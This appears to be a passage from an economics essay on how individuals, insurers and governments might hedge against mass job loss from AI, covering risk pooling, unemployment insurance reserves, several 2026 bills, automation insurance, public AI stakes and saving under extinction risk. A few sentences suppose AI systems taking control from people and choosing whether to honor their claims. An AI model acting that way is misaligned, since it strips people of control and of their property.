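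Suppose *n* people each face an uncertain loss with standard deviation σ, a measure of how far the loss typically falls from its average. (This σ has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution.) Each pair of losses has correlation ρ. If the group shares its losses equally, each member pays the average loss. The variance of the total is *n*σ² from the individual losses plus ρσ² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives

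variance of the average loss = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

The second term shrinks toward zero as more people join the pool, but the first doesn't depend on *n*, so it stays the same however large the pool gets.

If each worker has a 5% chance of losing $40,000 this year, the expected loss is $2,000 per worker, with a standard deviation of about $8,700.

| Workers in the pool | Standard deviation of the average loss if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.2 |
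|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,700 | $8,700 |
| 100 | $870 | $4,000 |
| 10,000 | $87 | $3,900 |
| 1,000,000 | $9 | $3,900 |

If a million workers' losses were independent, an insurer that charged each worker $2,030 would almost certainly have enough money to pay every claim. If the correlation between their losses, ρ, is 0.2, the standard deviation of the total loss is nearly twice the expected loss, and insuring more workers hardly reduces that ratio.

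Even a correlation of 0.2 could bankrupt an insurer. It would arise if each year had a one-in-ten chance of being a disaster in which 34% of workers lost the $40,000, while just under 2% lost it in a normal year. An insurer charging $2,000 a head would then pay out about $700 a head in a normal year and owe about $13,700 in a disaster. Nine normal years of savings would just cover the shortfall from one disaster, but the insurer would be bankrupt if the disaster came first.

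Governments can cope with shared risk better than insurers can, because they can borrow in a bad year and collect the taxes later. This works for recessions, since most of the unemployed eventually find jobs and start paying taxes again, but people who permanently lose their work to AI might not.

In 1962 the Norwegian economist Karl Borch worked out the best that any pool can do. Under full pooling, what each member has to spend depends only on the pool's total, and no longer on that member's own luck. More precisely, for any two members *i* and *j*, the ratio

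*u*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ) / *u*ⱼ′(*c*ⱼ)

is the same in every possible future. Here *c* is what a member has to spend and *u*′ is marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more unit of money, which is smaller for a richer person. If the ratio differed between two futures, both members could gain by trading money in one future for money in the other. Once they have made all such trades, each person bears only common risk, and the members who mind risk least carry more of it.

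Two farmers whose fields flood in different years can protect each other by sharing their harvests, but if a drought ruins both harvests, neither has grain to share.

### How mass job loss differs from a recession

A recession is like the drought, because wages fall along with the output that could pay for support. If AI takes people's jobs, wages would fall while output rose. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. In a recession, output might fall to 95, leaving workers with 57 and owners with 38. After mass automation, output might be 200, with 20 going to workers and 180 to owners. Taxing the owners' income at about 22% and giving the revenue to workers would bring workers back to 60, and the owners would still have 3.5 times as much as before automation.

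Borch's result implies that if workers and owners had fully pooled their risks beforehand, nobody would be poorer after automation, because the total has doubled. The loss is a common risk among workers, but mostly an individual risk in a pool that includes owners. The money to compensate workers would therefore exist, but it would belong to the owners, and a fund that only workers paid into couldn't draw on it. Owners might agree to share while they are still unsure who will win, but once they have won, they have no selfish reason to join, and compensation then depends on taxes and politics.

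Insurance and public safety nets can't help if a catastrophe kills everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. If people survive but lose control to AI systems, their claims would be paid only to the extent that those systems chose to honor them.

In the comments under *You will be OK*, Barak rejected the worry about a missing safety net because he expects outcomes to be highly correlated across people. He is right at the extremes, since few people would need a safety net if AI made nearly everyone rich, and a safety net couldn't help anyone if AI killed everyone.

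But split outcomes can matter even when the correlation is high. In the opening example, ρ was 0.71 and each person had a 31% chance of doing badly, of which 10 percentage points came from a shared catastrophe and 21 from a split outcome. So about two thirds of a person's chance of doing badly lay in futures where other people had done well and could have paid for a safety net. If the chance of catastrophe is 92%, that share is only about 2%. The value of a safety net depends on how likely a split outcome is, and ρ is a poor guide to that.

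Barak could make a better argument from politics. If most voters lose their jobs in the same year, they can vote themselves support, whereas a small group like the handloom weavers is easy to ignore. When the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work in 2020, Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment payment, at a cost of $275 billion in that fiscal year alone. But Congress borrowed that money expecting the economy to recover within a few years. Voters who lost their jobs to AI would be asking for permanent support, and they would have to win it from owners who might by then have much more political influence than they do.

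### The state of unemployment insurance

American states run the country's main insurance pool for lost wages. Employers pay a tax on wages into each state's fund, which pays benefits to workers who lose their jobs. States build up reserves in good years because they expect more claims in recessions.

The pandemic severely tested state unemployment insurance. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook*, regular state benefits rose from $26.9 billion in fiscal 2019 to $125.3 billion in fiscal 2020, while revenue from the state taxes that fund them rose only from $34.6 billion to $36.9 billion. Many states had to borrow from the federal government, and the department's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* puts the total borrowed since January 2020 at $111 billion. At the start of 2026, states still owed $21.4 billion. California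 owed nearly all of it and had about $20 million in its own fund.

The funds held $75.3 billion in total. Only 18 met the recommended minimum, which is enough money to pay a year of benefits at the average cost of the three most expensive years in the past 20. Before the pandemic, 31 met it.

The average unemployment benefit is about $469 a week. If AI put another ten million people on benefits, about 6% of covered workers, the added benefits would cost $4.7 billion a week, and the entire reserve would last about 16 weeks. The U.S. Department of Labor expects reserves minus loans to reach $132 billion by 2031, but it assumes unemployment of 3.7%.

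A tax on wages is also a poor way to fund protection against AI, because if income moves from wages to profits, the tax brings in less just as claims rise. Many states make this worse by taxing each worker's pay only up to a limit. *Back to the base-ics* (Raderman, 2026) found that in states that don't raise the limit as wages grow, the taxed share of pay has shrunk significantly over 25 years, and higher tax rates haven't made up for it.

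Many people who need unemployment benefits already don't get them. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that benefit claims in 2026 haven't risen along with unemployment, which researchers attribute partly to the different rules in each state. People who have never had a job, including graduates whom no employer has hired, usually can't claim.

### Benefits that grow when jobs disappear

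In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the bill would set national minimum standards for benefits and let people claim for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. Gig workers and others outside the usual system would get a separate allowance. Workers displaced by technology would get extra support while they retrained, for up to 26 more weeks by one account and up to two years by another.

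Wyden also wants a new tax on data center operators and an end to several of their tax breaks. These changes may matter more than the extra weeks, because they would take money from an industry that does well when AI does well. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would likewise have the industry pay for an AI Horizon Fund to support training and a stronger safety net. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

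An automatic trigger is useful because Congress doesn't have to reach agreement during the crisis. But unemployment is an awkward trigger for job loss from AI. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. If a million people concluded that AI had made their skills worthless and stopped looking, the rate would fall. Severe job losses in one occupation or age group could also leave the national rate well below 8.5%.

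CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many of the bills now before Congress focus on training. The philosopher Tom Parr had already made a case for training in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (2022). He asks what protection people would choose if they could insure themselves against automation through public policy, and concludes that they would want retraining and policies that create jobs, as well as benefits. This approach is attractive partly because it relies on people's own attitudes to the risk, so the government doesn't have to decide whether work is good for them.

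But retraining is useful only if the risks to different occupations are fairly independent. A translator can become a nurse if hospitals are still hiring nurses, but if AI is learning to do both jobs, retraining delays the problem by a year or two. People choosing insurance in Parr's way would probably want less training and more cash as these risks became more correlated.

Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that labor unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. He wants to rebuild the safety net and the labor movement together, at a time when union membership is at a historic low. People who leave work normally lose their union and their power to strike, a problem the other plans leave unsolved. If the union also paid their benefits, they would still belong to an organization that could press the government to keep funding those benefits.

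### Hanson's insurance against mass automation

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a private scheme, called robots-take-most-jobs insurance, that would bring owners into the pool before anyone knows who will win. It starts with a precise definition of the disaster. In one version, the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years and before a set deadline.

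An organizer then buys assets that should keep much of their value whether or not the disaster happens, such as global index funds of shares, bonds and real estate. The organizer splits each unit of the fund into two claims. One becomes a full unit if the disaster happens by the deadline, and the other becomes a full unit if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay, so the organizer takes no risk, and the prices of the two claims should add up to the price of one unit.

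Workers buy the claims that pay in a disaster, and investors buy the others. Suppose a unit of the fund costs $100, the disaster claim sells for $5, and the other claim sells for $95. If a disaster happens before the deadline, the worker gets a full unit to sell for living expenses, and the investor loses $95. If no disaster happens by then, the worker loses $5 and the investor gets a full unit for $95, which is a better return than buying the fund directly.

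As each deadline approaches, workers switch to claims with a later one. A worker who loses a job early can sell some claims before the disaster is official, at a price that should rise as the disaster becomes more likely. The prices also serve as a running forecast, since a price of $5 out of $100 suggests about a 5% chance of disaster, or less if traders expect the fund to be worth more after automation.

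An ordinary insurer would go bankrupt if it had to pay every worker at once. Hanson's scheme avoids this because the organizer holds the assets from the start. It also follows Borch's logic, since investors with a lot of capital give some of it up in the future where capital does best and wages do worst.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% annual risk of losing it would cost about $300 a year. But that premium would cover only one year's wages. To replace them indefinitely, a worker would need a fund of about $600,000 paying 5% a year. Insuring for that amount at the same odds would cost $6,000 a year, a fifth of the worker's wage. If automation raised returns to 15%, a fund of $200,000 would be enough, and the premium would fall to $2,000 a year.

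Many workers couldn't afford even that, and current regulations may prevent anyone from selling them such claims. Hanson suggests that technology companies could buy claims for their employees, and cities or regions for their residents. He prefers relying on global assets to planning on local taxes, because a region that loses its main industry may have nobody left to tax.

The definition of the disaster leaves a larger gap in coverage. If participation fell to 15%, or took 12 years to fall below 10%, the claims would pay nothing. The insurance is designed for sudden, nearly complete automation, so it would do little for a call center agent who loses a job while most people are still working.

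Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that if mass unemployment transforms society in bad ways, people with insurance still suffer. Hanson replied that the more people have insurance, the less bad society gets. Both points seem right. A few thousand policyholders could do nothing about riots or a coup, but if nearly every worker were insured, far fewer people would be desperate. Hanson's reply is weaker if governments or AI systems stop respecting property.

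### Public funds that own AI companies

A public fund could protect people who would never buy such a claim. If the government owns shares in AI companies, those shares should rise in value in the futures where AI replaces the most workers. They would be a hedge, an asset that pays off when its holder would otherwise be badly off.

The largest proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The bill would make certain AI companies transfer half of their equity to a fund under a seven-member commission (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026). The government would also get voting rights and seats on company boards. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) puts the fund's estimated value at $7 trillion. An initial dividend of 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. The fund could also pay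 for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

The dividend would have to grow 30-fold to replace a $30,000 wage. It might do so if AI companies' profits grew that much because AI was doing most of the work. But if competition passes most of the value on to customers, as Nordhaus found with earlier inventions, the fund could stay small while jobs disappear. The gains might also go to companies the government doesn't own, such as chipmakers or foreign labs. A general tax on capital income would cover more of those gains.

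The Congressional Research Service has warned that companies and shareholders could challenge the transfer in court. Voluntary stakes would avoid that problem. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). President Trump has also spoken favorably of public ownership, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

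Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company, if stockholders approve. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund might give to nonprofits or pay "specific populations", but the company has not decided who would benefit or how. *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (The National, 2026) adds that the labor market could be one focus, and that Elon Musk has promised every American child a share of SpaceX.

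These sums are small for now. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, so a 5% stake would be worth about $50 billion. If the fund spent 5% of that each year on direct payments, each American would get about $7. The shares would have to be worth more than 100 times as much for the payments to match Sanders's first dividend.

Public ownership could also change how the government behaves. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to protect themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and trouble making a profit. If so, the public would be insuring the companies. A government that relied on AI dividends to pay millions of people would also lose money whenever it delayed a risky model, so a fund meant to help those who lose out from AI could make a catastrophe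 for everyone more likely.

### Windfall promises

An AI company can instead commit in advance to sharing its profits through a windfall clause. As Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes it, the company promises to donate much of its windfall if its profits reach something on the order of 1% of the world's output, currently roughly $1 trillion a year.

The promise costs little today because any one company is unlikely to make such large profits. That makes it easy to sign, and signing it is close to making a deal before anyone knows who will win. But investors might prefer to fund companies that haven't signed, which would make those that have less likely to end up with the windfall. A company that did get the windfall might also be powerful enough to break its promise.

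What people received would depend on how automation happened, because each design responds to something different.

| Design | Some jobs go | Most jobs go, AI companies earn huge profits | Most jobs go, competition keeps AI profits low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Pays for a limited time | Pays until the money runs out | Pays until the money runs out |
| Hanson's insurance | Nothing | Pays if the change is fast enough | Pays if the change is fast enough |
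| Public fund of AI shares | Small dividend | Large dividend | Small dividend |
| Windfall promise | Nothing | Pays if the winner signed | Nothing |

A country could combine them. Unemployment benefits with a better source of money would suit the transition, when most people still have jobs, and the others would suit the period after it better. None of them would do much for a worker whose benefits ran out after a year, while AI profits were still modest and most other people had jobs. That worker would need an ordinary welfare system.

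### Payments across borders

Most of these plans cover a single country, but the jobs and the profits may be in different countries. If software from California replaces call center agents in Manila, the Philippine government loses the taxes those agents paid and has no AI company to tax instead. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, asks how governments without strong tax bases or welfare systems would manage rapid job losses. In such a country, the losses would affect many people at once, so only a pool that includes richer countries could cover them.

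Yelizarova argues in *The Missing Institution* for a global dividend system that would share AI wealth across borders. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, an organization named after a proposed fund that would manage the proceeds of windfall clauses. The fund's assets would belong to all of humanity. It would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, because the money goes furthest with them, and then gradually raise the minimum for everyone.

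No government has committed to such a system. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* says that most governments are only beginning to consider the economic effects of AI and that no clear plan exists for responding to a large disruption. Hanson's claims would need no treaty, since people anywhere could in principle buy a share of a global fund, but the people most at risk would be the least able to afford them.

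Sanders's fund illustrates how much depends on who is included in the pool. Under the bill, the dividends would go to Americans. The fund's first $350 billion would come to about $1,000 for each American, or about $42 for each person in the world. That $350 billion is also slightly more than the estimated yearly cost of nearly ending extreme poverty.

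## What individuals can and cannot hedge

People whom no public plan protects have to protect themselves, usually by saving. On a podcast in January 2026, Elon Musk told listeners not to put money aside for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "it won't matter". As Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (2026), Musk expects AI and robots to make goods, education and medical care so plentiful that everyone can have whatever they want. Some pessimists also see no point in saving for retirement, because they don't expect to live that long.

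Together, the two views imply that everyone will share the same outcome, either wealth or death, and that money saved today will be useless in both cases.

### How much to save if savings may not matter

Suppose a person has wealth *W*, saves an amount *s* for later and spends the rest now. Let *q* be the probability that the savings will matter, meaning that the person is alive, is not already rich for some other reason, and can still spend the money. In all other futures an extra dollar is worth nothing. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of spending, so that doubling what someone spends always adds the same amount of wellbeing. The person then chooses *s* to maximize

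ln(*W* − *s*) + *q* ln(*s*).

At the best *s*, one more dollar does as much good saved as spent. That means 1/(*W* − *s*) = *q*/*s*, which gives

*s* = *qW* / (1 + *q*).

A simpler rule of thumb is to start from the normal amount and cut it in proportion to *q*. The two give different answers.

| Chance that savings will matter (*q*) | Best share of wealth to save | Share under the proportional rule |
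|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 20% | 17% | 10% |

Musk is right about the extreme case, since a person who is certain that savings won't matter should save nothing. He is also right that people who take his forecast seriously should save less than they otherwise would. But the best amount to save falls much more slowly than *q*, the probability that savings will be needed. Someone who is 80% sure that savings will be useless should still save a third as much as someone who is sure they will be needed. Cutting savings in proportion to *q* would leave too little, because the less a person has saved, the more each saved dollar is worth in the futures where savings are needed.

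The rule can also go wrong if *q* is defined too narrowly. One version sets *q* to the chance that AI has not transformed the economy by the time a person retires. That leaves out futures in which AI does transform the economy but the person gets none of the gains.

In the opening example, each person had a 21% chance of losing out in a split. If savings matter only to those who lose out, *q* is 0.21, and the best amount to save is about 17% of wealth. The correlation ρ in that example was 0.71, so even someone who believes people's fates are closely tied should save about a third of the normal amount.

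The formula does not include the return on savings. A higher return means each saved dollar buys more later, but it also means the saver can save fewer dollars to meet the same need, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel. Expecting AI to raise investment returns sharply is therefore not, by itself, a reason to save more or less.

### When AI takes the wage

The formula assumes that the person will later have no income except savings. Most people also expect wages or a pension, which a split outcome could take away.

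Suppose someone has $100,000 to spend now and will earn $50,000 later if AI changes little. There is a 50% chance that AI changes little and a 50% chance that everyone ends up dead or rich. Ignoring interest, this person should save nothing. Savings would help only if AI changes little, which is just 50% likely, and the person will already have a wage in that case.

Suppose the chance that savings will matter is still 50%, but this includes a 20% chance that AI takes the job and nothing replaces the wage. The best amount to save then rises from nothing to about $23,000. Even if the chance of losing the wage is only 5%, the best amount is about $12,000.

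Logarithmic utility makes these numbers somewhat too high, because it treats having nothing as infinitely bad. If people who lost their wages could get a $10,000 welfare payment, the best amount to save in the 20% case would be about $17,000 instead of $23,000, because the payment would partly replace private savings.

How much someone should save therefore depends on how likely AI is to transform the economy, and depends heavily on how likely it is to do so while leaving them without an income. People hurrying to make money before they fall into a "permanent underclass" seem to think this quite likely, and they save more because of AI, whereas Musk would have them save less.

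### Whether people who expect a catastrophe save less

The Cold War provides a partial test of whether people save less when they doubt they will live to spend the money. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or more. By 1989 the figure had dropped to 29%. If the idea is right, Americans should have saved less when more of them feared war.

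Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added measures of fear to a standard statistical model of American saving. One was the "doomsday clock" of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose editors move its hands closer to midnight when they think nuclear war is more likely. Another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. In every version of the test, greater fear went with a substantially lower private saving rate, but Slemrod did not consider the results conclusive. Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, used opinion polls as well as the clock and found a similar effect in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

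National trends like these can coincide by accident, but the pattern also appears among individuals. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after adjustment for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. But there were only 431 respondents, and anxious people may differ from calm ones in ways that surveys don't record.

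Better evidence about cause and effect comes from studies of people whose own life expectancy changed. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews several. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Expecting extinction should discourage saving even more than expecting to die of an illness does, because a dying parent may still save for their children.

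### Waiting to save, and where to put the money

According to an often repeated story, researchers at RAND, a think tank that studied nuclear strategy, stopped saving for retirement in the early Cold War because they expected to die in a nuclear war. The war never came, but the mistake may not have hurt them much, because they had skills that employers wanted and could start saving again later.

Some people who expect AGI soon defend not saving in the same way. They argue that they can change their minds later, and that the next five or ten years should reveal a lot about where AI is heading. If it turns out to be safe and enormously productive, they say, they can start investing then, at the beginning of the greatest boom in history. They add that an optimist who saves now is giving up money while fairly poor to have more of it when they expect to be very rich.

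This argument works well for someone whose only fear is extinction, but badly for someone who might lose a job to AI, because a person needs an income to start saving again. The RAND researchers still had their salaries when they turned out to be wrong about the war. A programmer who wrongly expects AI to kill everyone might lose their job to it instead, and a boom in share prices doesn't help someone who has no money to invest.

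People who do save often worry about locking money away until an old age they may never reach. In the United States, growth in a Roth retirement account is tax-free after age 59½. Suppose someone puts in $10,000 of after-tax pay and it grows to $50,000. At 60, they can withdraw all of it tax-free. If they took it all out at 45, they would owe income tax and a 10% penalty on the $40,000 of growth, or $13,600 if they pay tax at 24%. In an ordinary investment account, a 15% tax on the same growth would be $6,000 at either age.

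The Roth account is therefore better on average if the chance of needing all the money early is below about 44%. Only futures in which money matters should count toward that chance, since the penalty won't affect anyone who is dead or extremely rich. So a person could be 80% sure that AI will make savings useless before they turn 60 and still do better with the Roth account.

The money is also easier to reach than it seems. The saver can usually withdraw the original $10,000 without tax or penalty by first moving it into an individual account. If an employer matches contributions, the match alone can outweigh the penalty. Retirement accounts also have some protection in bankruptcy, and many means tests for public benefits exclude them. Both protections would help someone who loses a career to AI while most other people still have theirs.

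### AI shares as a hedge against AI

Savers can also look for investments that do best when they lose wages to AI. Shares in AI companies are the obvious candidate, and *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) works out what that protection might be worth to investors. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write almost all of the paper. He gave them an outline and a set of tests, picked the best of five drafts and fixed a handful of errors by hand. In the preface, which he wrote himself, he explains where the agents struggled.

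In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy larger but shrinks the typical household's share of it. The displacement parameter, φ (phi), is the fraction of its former share that the household keeps. In the baseline, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% and φ is 0.5. The household's consumption therefore falls by 25%, to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its previous level.

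AI companies' dividends, by contrast, grow to 3.2 times their earlier size after the singularity, because their share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32% while the total grows by half. Other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. Investors will pay extra for shares that do well when they need money most. How much extra depends on how likely they think a singularity is.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares | Ratio |
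|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

The high price is in effect an insurance premium. When AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends, their owner receives half as much income from the same investment as long as the singularity doesn't come. The risk of extinction lowers the price of AI shares because investors can't benefit from them if everyone dies. If a fifth of singularities killed everyone, AI shares would pay off in only the other four fifths.

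The household still loses 25% after counting the income from its investments, partly because founders and early investors hold much of the AI industry in private stakes that the public can't buy. This becomes less of a problem when companies sell shares on the stock market, as SpaceX has done. But some of the companies that will take people's jobs may not exist yet, so nobody can buy shares in them.

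One household could protect itself further by buying more AI shares than its neighbors. Households cannot all do this with the shares already on the market, because every buyer needs a seller, and a household that sells has less protection than before. If they all tried, they would bid up the price.

The hedge might also fail to pay. Chow and his coauthors point out that a company might have signed a windfall clause, or a government might nationalize it. The public might not be able to invest in the company that builds transformative AI. Fast growth could also raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today, so average share prices could fall even as profits rise.

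Chen's paper compares its results with the shares of technology companies, which have risen faster than the rest of the market since 2015. The comparison is at most weak evidence, because those companies' profits also grew quickly, which would have raised their share prices even if nobody had bought the shares as insurance.

### Blocking AI or sharing its gains

A household that can't insure itself against AI might prefer that nobody build it. In one of the paper's examples, a singularity is more than twice as likely to raise the household's share of consumption as to lower it. A very cautious household would still give up 1% of its consumption forever to stop AI, because it has no other way to avoid the bad case. If it could buy a stake in the private AI companies, it would let development go ahead.

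In the preface, Chen calls this result, Proposition 3, incorrect as written and blames his own instructions, which should have told the agents to leave out extinction. The result holds if extinction risk is excluded, but the numerical example includes a 5% risk that a singularity kills everyone, so it isn't a clean illustration. The simpler idea behind the result is still plausible. Some people may oppose AI because they could lose a lot from it and can't insure themselves, even if they expect it to be good on average.

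Government transfers could replace the missing insurance. Chen models a government that taxes the AI owners and gives the money to households, but wastes a fraction of it that rises with the tax rate. In an extreme case, the economy grows tenfold while the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves. A 30% tax on the owners' consumption would then raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its level before the singularity, even if the government wasted 27% of the revenue. In the baseline, where the economy grows by half, the same tax with the same waste would leave the household about 6% better off than before.

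Transfers like these reduce households' need for AI shares as a hedge, so the shares are worth less to them. The model assumes the hard part, that the government can collect the tax and will choose to.

### Why nobody can profit from the end of the world

No share or insurance policy can hedge extinction. The investor Peter Thiel argued in a 2008 essay for the Hoover Institution that people who invest for an apocalypse miss good opportunities if it never comes, and if it does come, their gold coins are worthless because there is nothing left to buy.

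Thiel suggests that investors, instead of ignoring the risk, ask what the world would look like if it avoided catastrophe and which investments would do surprisingly well there. Barak similarly advises concentrating on the futures in which doom doesn't happen. But Thiel's definition of an apocalypse covers any future in which capitalism fails, including one in which wars and crises drive rich countries into fascism or anarchy. People would survive some of those futures, so food, useful skills and helpful neighbors might be worth having even if shares were not.

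A person who correctly predicts doom can gain from it only by spending the money beforehand. They can borrow, spend the loan and never repay it. But this works only until the lender asks for the money back, and a borrower who is wrong about the date may go bankrupt. An investor could also bet that others will soon become frightened too, and sell before the end, but this pays only if those people change their minds in time.

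### What interest rates can reveal

If investors in general expected to be dead or rich, they would have little reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract their money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument online in January 2023. With logarithmic utility, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is roughly

impatience + expected growth in spending + yearly chance of extinction.

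If impatience adds 1 percentage point and expected growth adds 2, the real interest rate is about 3%. It would be about 31% if investors expected growth of 30% a year, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, and about 13% if they expected ordinary growth and a 10% yearly chance of extinction. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the markets were badly wrong.

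Growth and interest rates are linked in the data, but only loosely. Across many countries, when forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real rates were on average about half a point higher. Many other things also moved rates, but a change as large as 30% growth should still stand out.

Rates have risen since then. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was around 3%, near an 18-year high. Investors and analysts attribute much of this to heavy borrowing by governments and large technology companies. The technology companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds so far that year, about twice as much as in all of 2025. This shows that AI companies want a lot of money now, but it doesn't show that savers expect AI to kill them or make them rich. A real yield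 of 3% is also about what the formula gives for an ordinary economy.

News about AI has had the opposite effect from the one the formula suggests. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading labs released major models. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Share prices showed no clear response, either for Nvidia, whose chips many AI labs use, or for large American companies in general.

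Estimates of the long-run real interest rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the changes in these estimates during the three-day windows around AI releases and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. The rise must therefore have happened at other times, and they call it a puzzle.

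Yields could fall because investors expect slower growth or think extinction is less likely than before. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors expect AI to make the economy grow. In one, AI might enrich people who own shares while cutting the incomes of those who buy safe bonds. The bond buyers would save more to prepare for their losses, which would lower yields. In another, the gains might go to rich households that save most of what they receive. In a third, faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

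The data don't show which explanation is right. But a fall in yields on good news about AI is hard to explain if investors expect AI to either kill everyone or make everyone rich. We would expect such a fall if many investors feared that others would gain from AI while they lost out.

### Who has anything to hedge with

The people most exposed to displacement tend to have the least to invest. Suppose a household would lose $10,000 a year in Chen's singularity. If AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend, and dividends then rise to 3.2 times their old level, the household would need about $120,000 of extra AI shares for the rise in its dividends to cover the loss. According to a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, fewer than half of American adults could cover a $2,000 expense from their savings. Only 55% had set aside three months' living expenses, down from 59% in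 2021.

Share ownership is even more unequal than wealth in general, as Trammell and Patel's figures showed, so a rise in AI share prices mostly protects people who already have other protection. Hanson's insurance against mass automation would need less money up front because it pays out only in a disaster, but workers can't buy it yet. For someone with no savings, being able to move quickly into another kind of work may be a better hedge than anything on the stock market, at least while there is other work to move into.

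People who do own shares depend on courts and police to enforce their claims. So do landowners, even though AI can't make more land and Chow and his coauthors think its value could soar if AI can replace workers but not land. If the authorities would respect property in only half of the futures in which someone needed savings, a *q* of 0.21 would fall to about 0.1, and the best amount to save would fall from 17% of wealth to just under 10%. Spreading the money across more companies wouldn't reduce this risk, because a government that stopped enforcing property rights would wipe out every shareholder's claims at once.

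## Whether one shared gamble is fairer than many separate ones

Spreading their money around can't protect people from a risk that ruins everyone at once, but such a risk might still be fairer than one that ruins only some people. For example, 100 people might each face a separate 10% chance of dying, or they might share a single gamble with a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that everyone lives.

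| | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 10% | 10% |
| Expected number of deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0.003% | 90% |
| Chance that everybody dies | Almost zero | 10% |

The correlation ρ between two people's outcomes is 0 when the risks are separate and 1 when the risk is shared. Separate risks will almost certainly kill somebody, and they have about a 94% chance of killing between 5 and 15 people. The shared risk will probably kill nobody. People who care only about their own survival have no reason to prefer either.

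### Fair chances and fair results

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that implies society shouldn't prefer one shared gamble to many separate ones, or the reverse, if each person's risk is the same. He assumed that society should handle risk consistently, by maximizing the expected value of some measure of how well things go, and that it should favor any change that improves everybody's prospects. The measure must then be a sum, possibly weighted, of people's utilities, which are numbers for how well each person fares. If 100 people each have a 90% chance of surviving, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected total is 100 × 0.9 = 90 in both cases.

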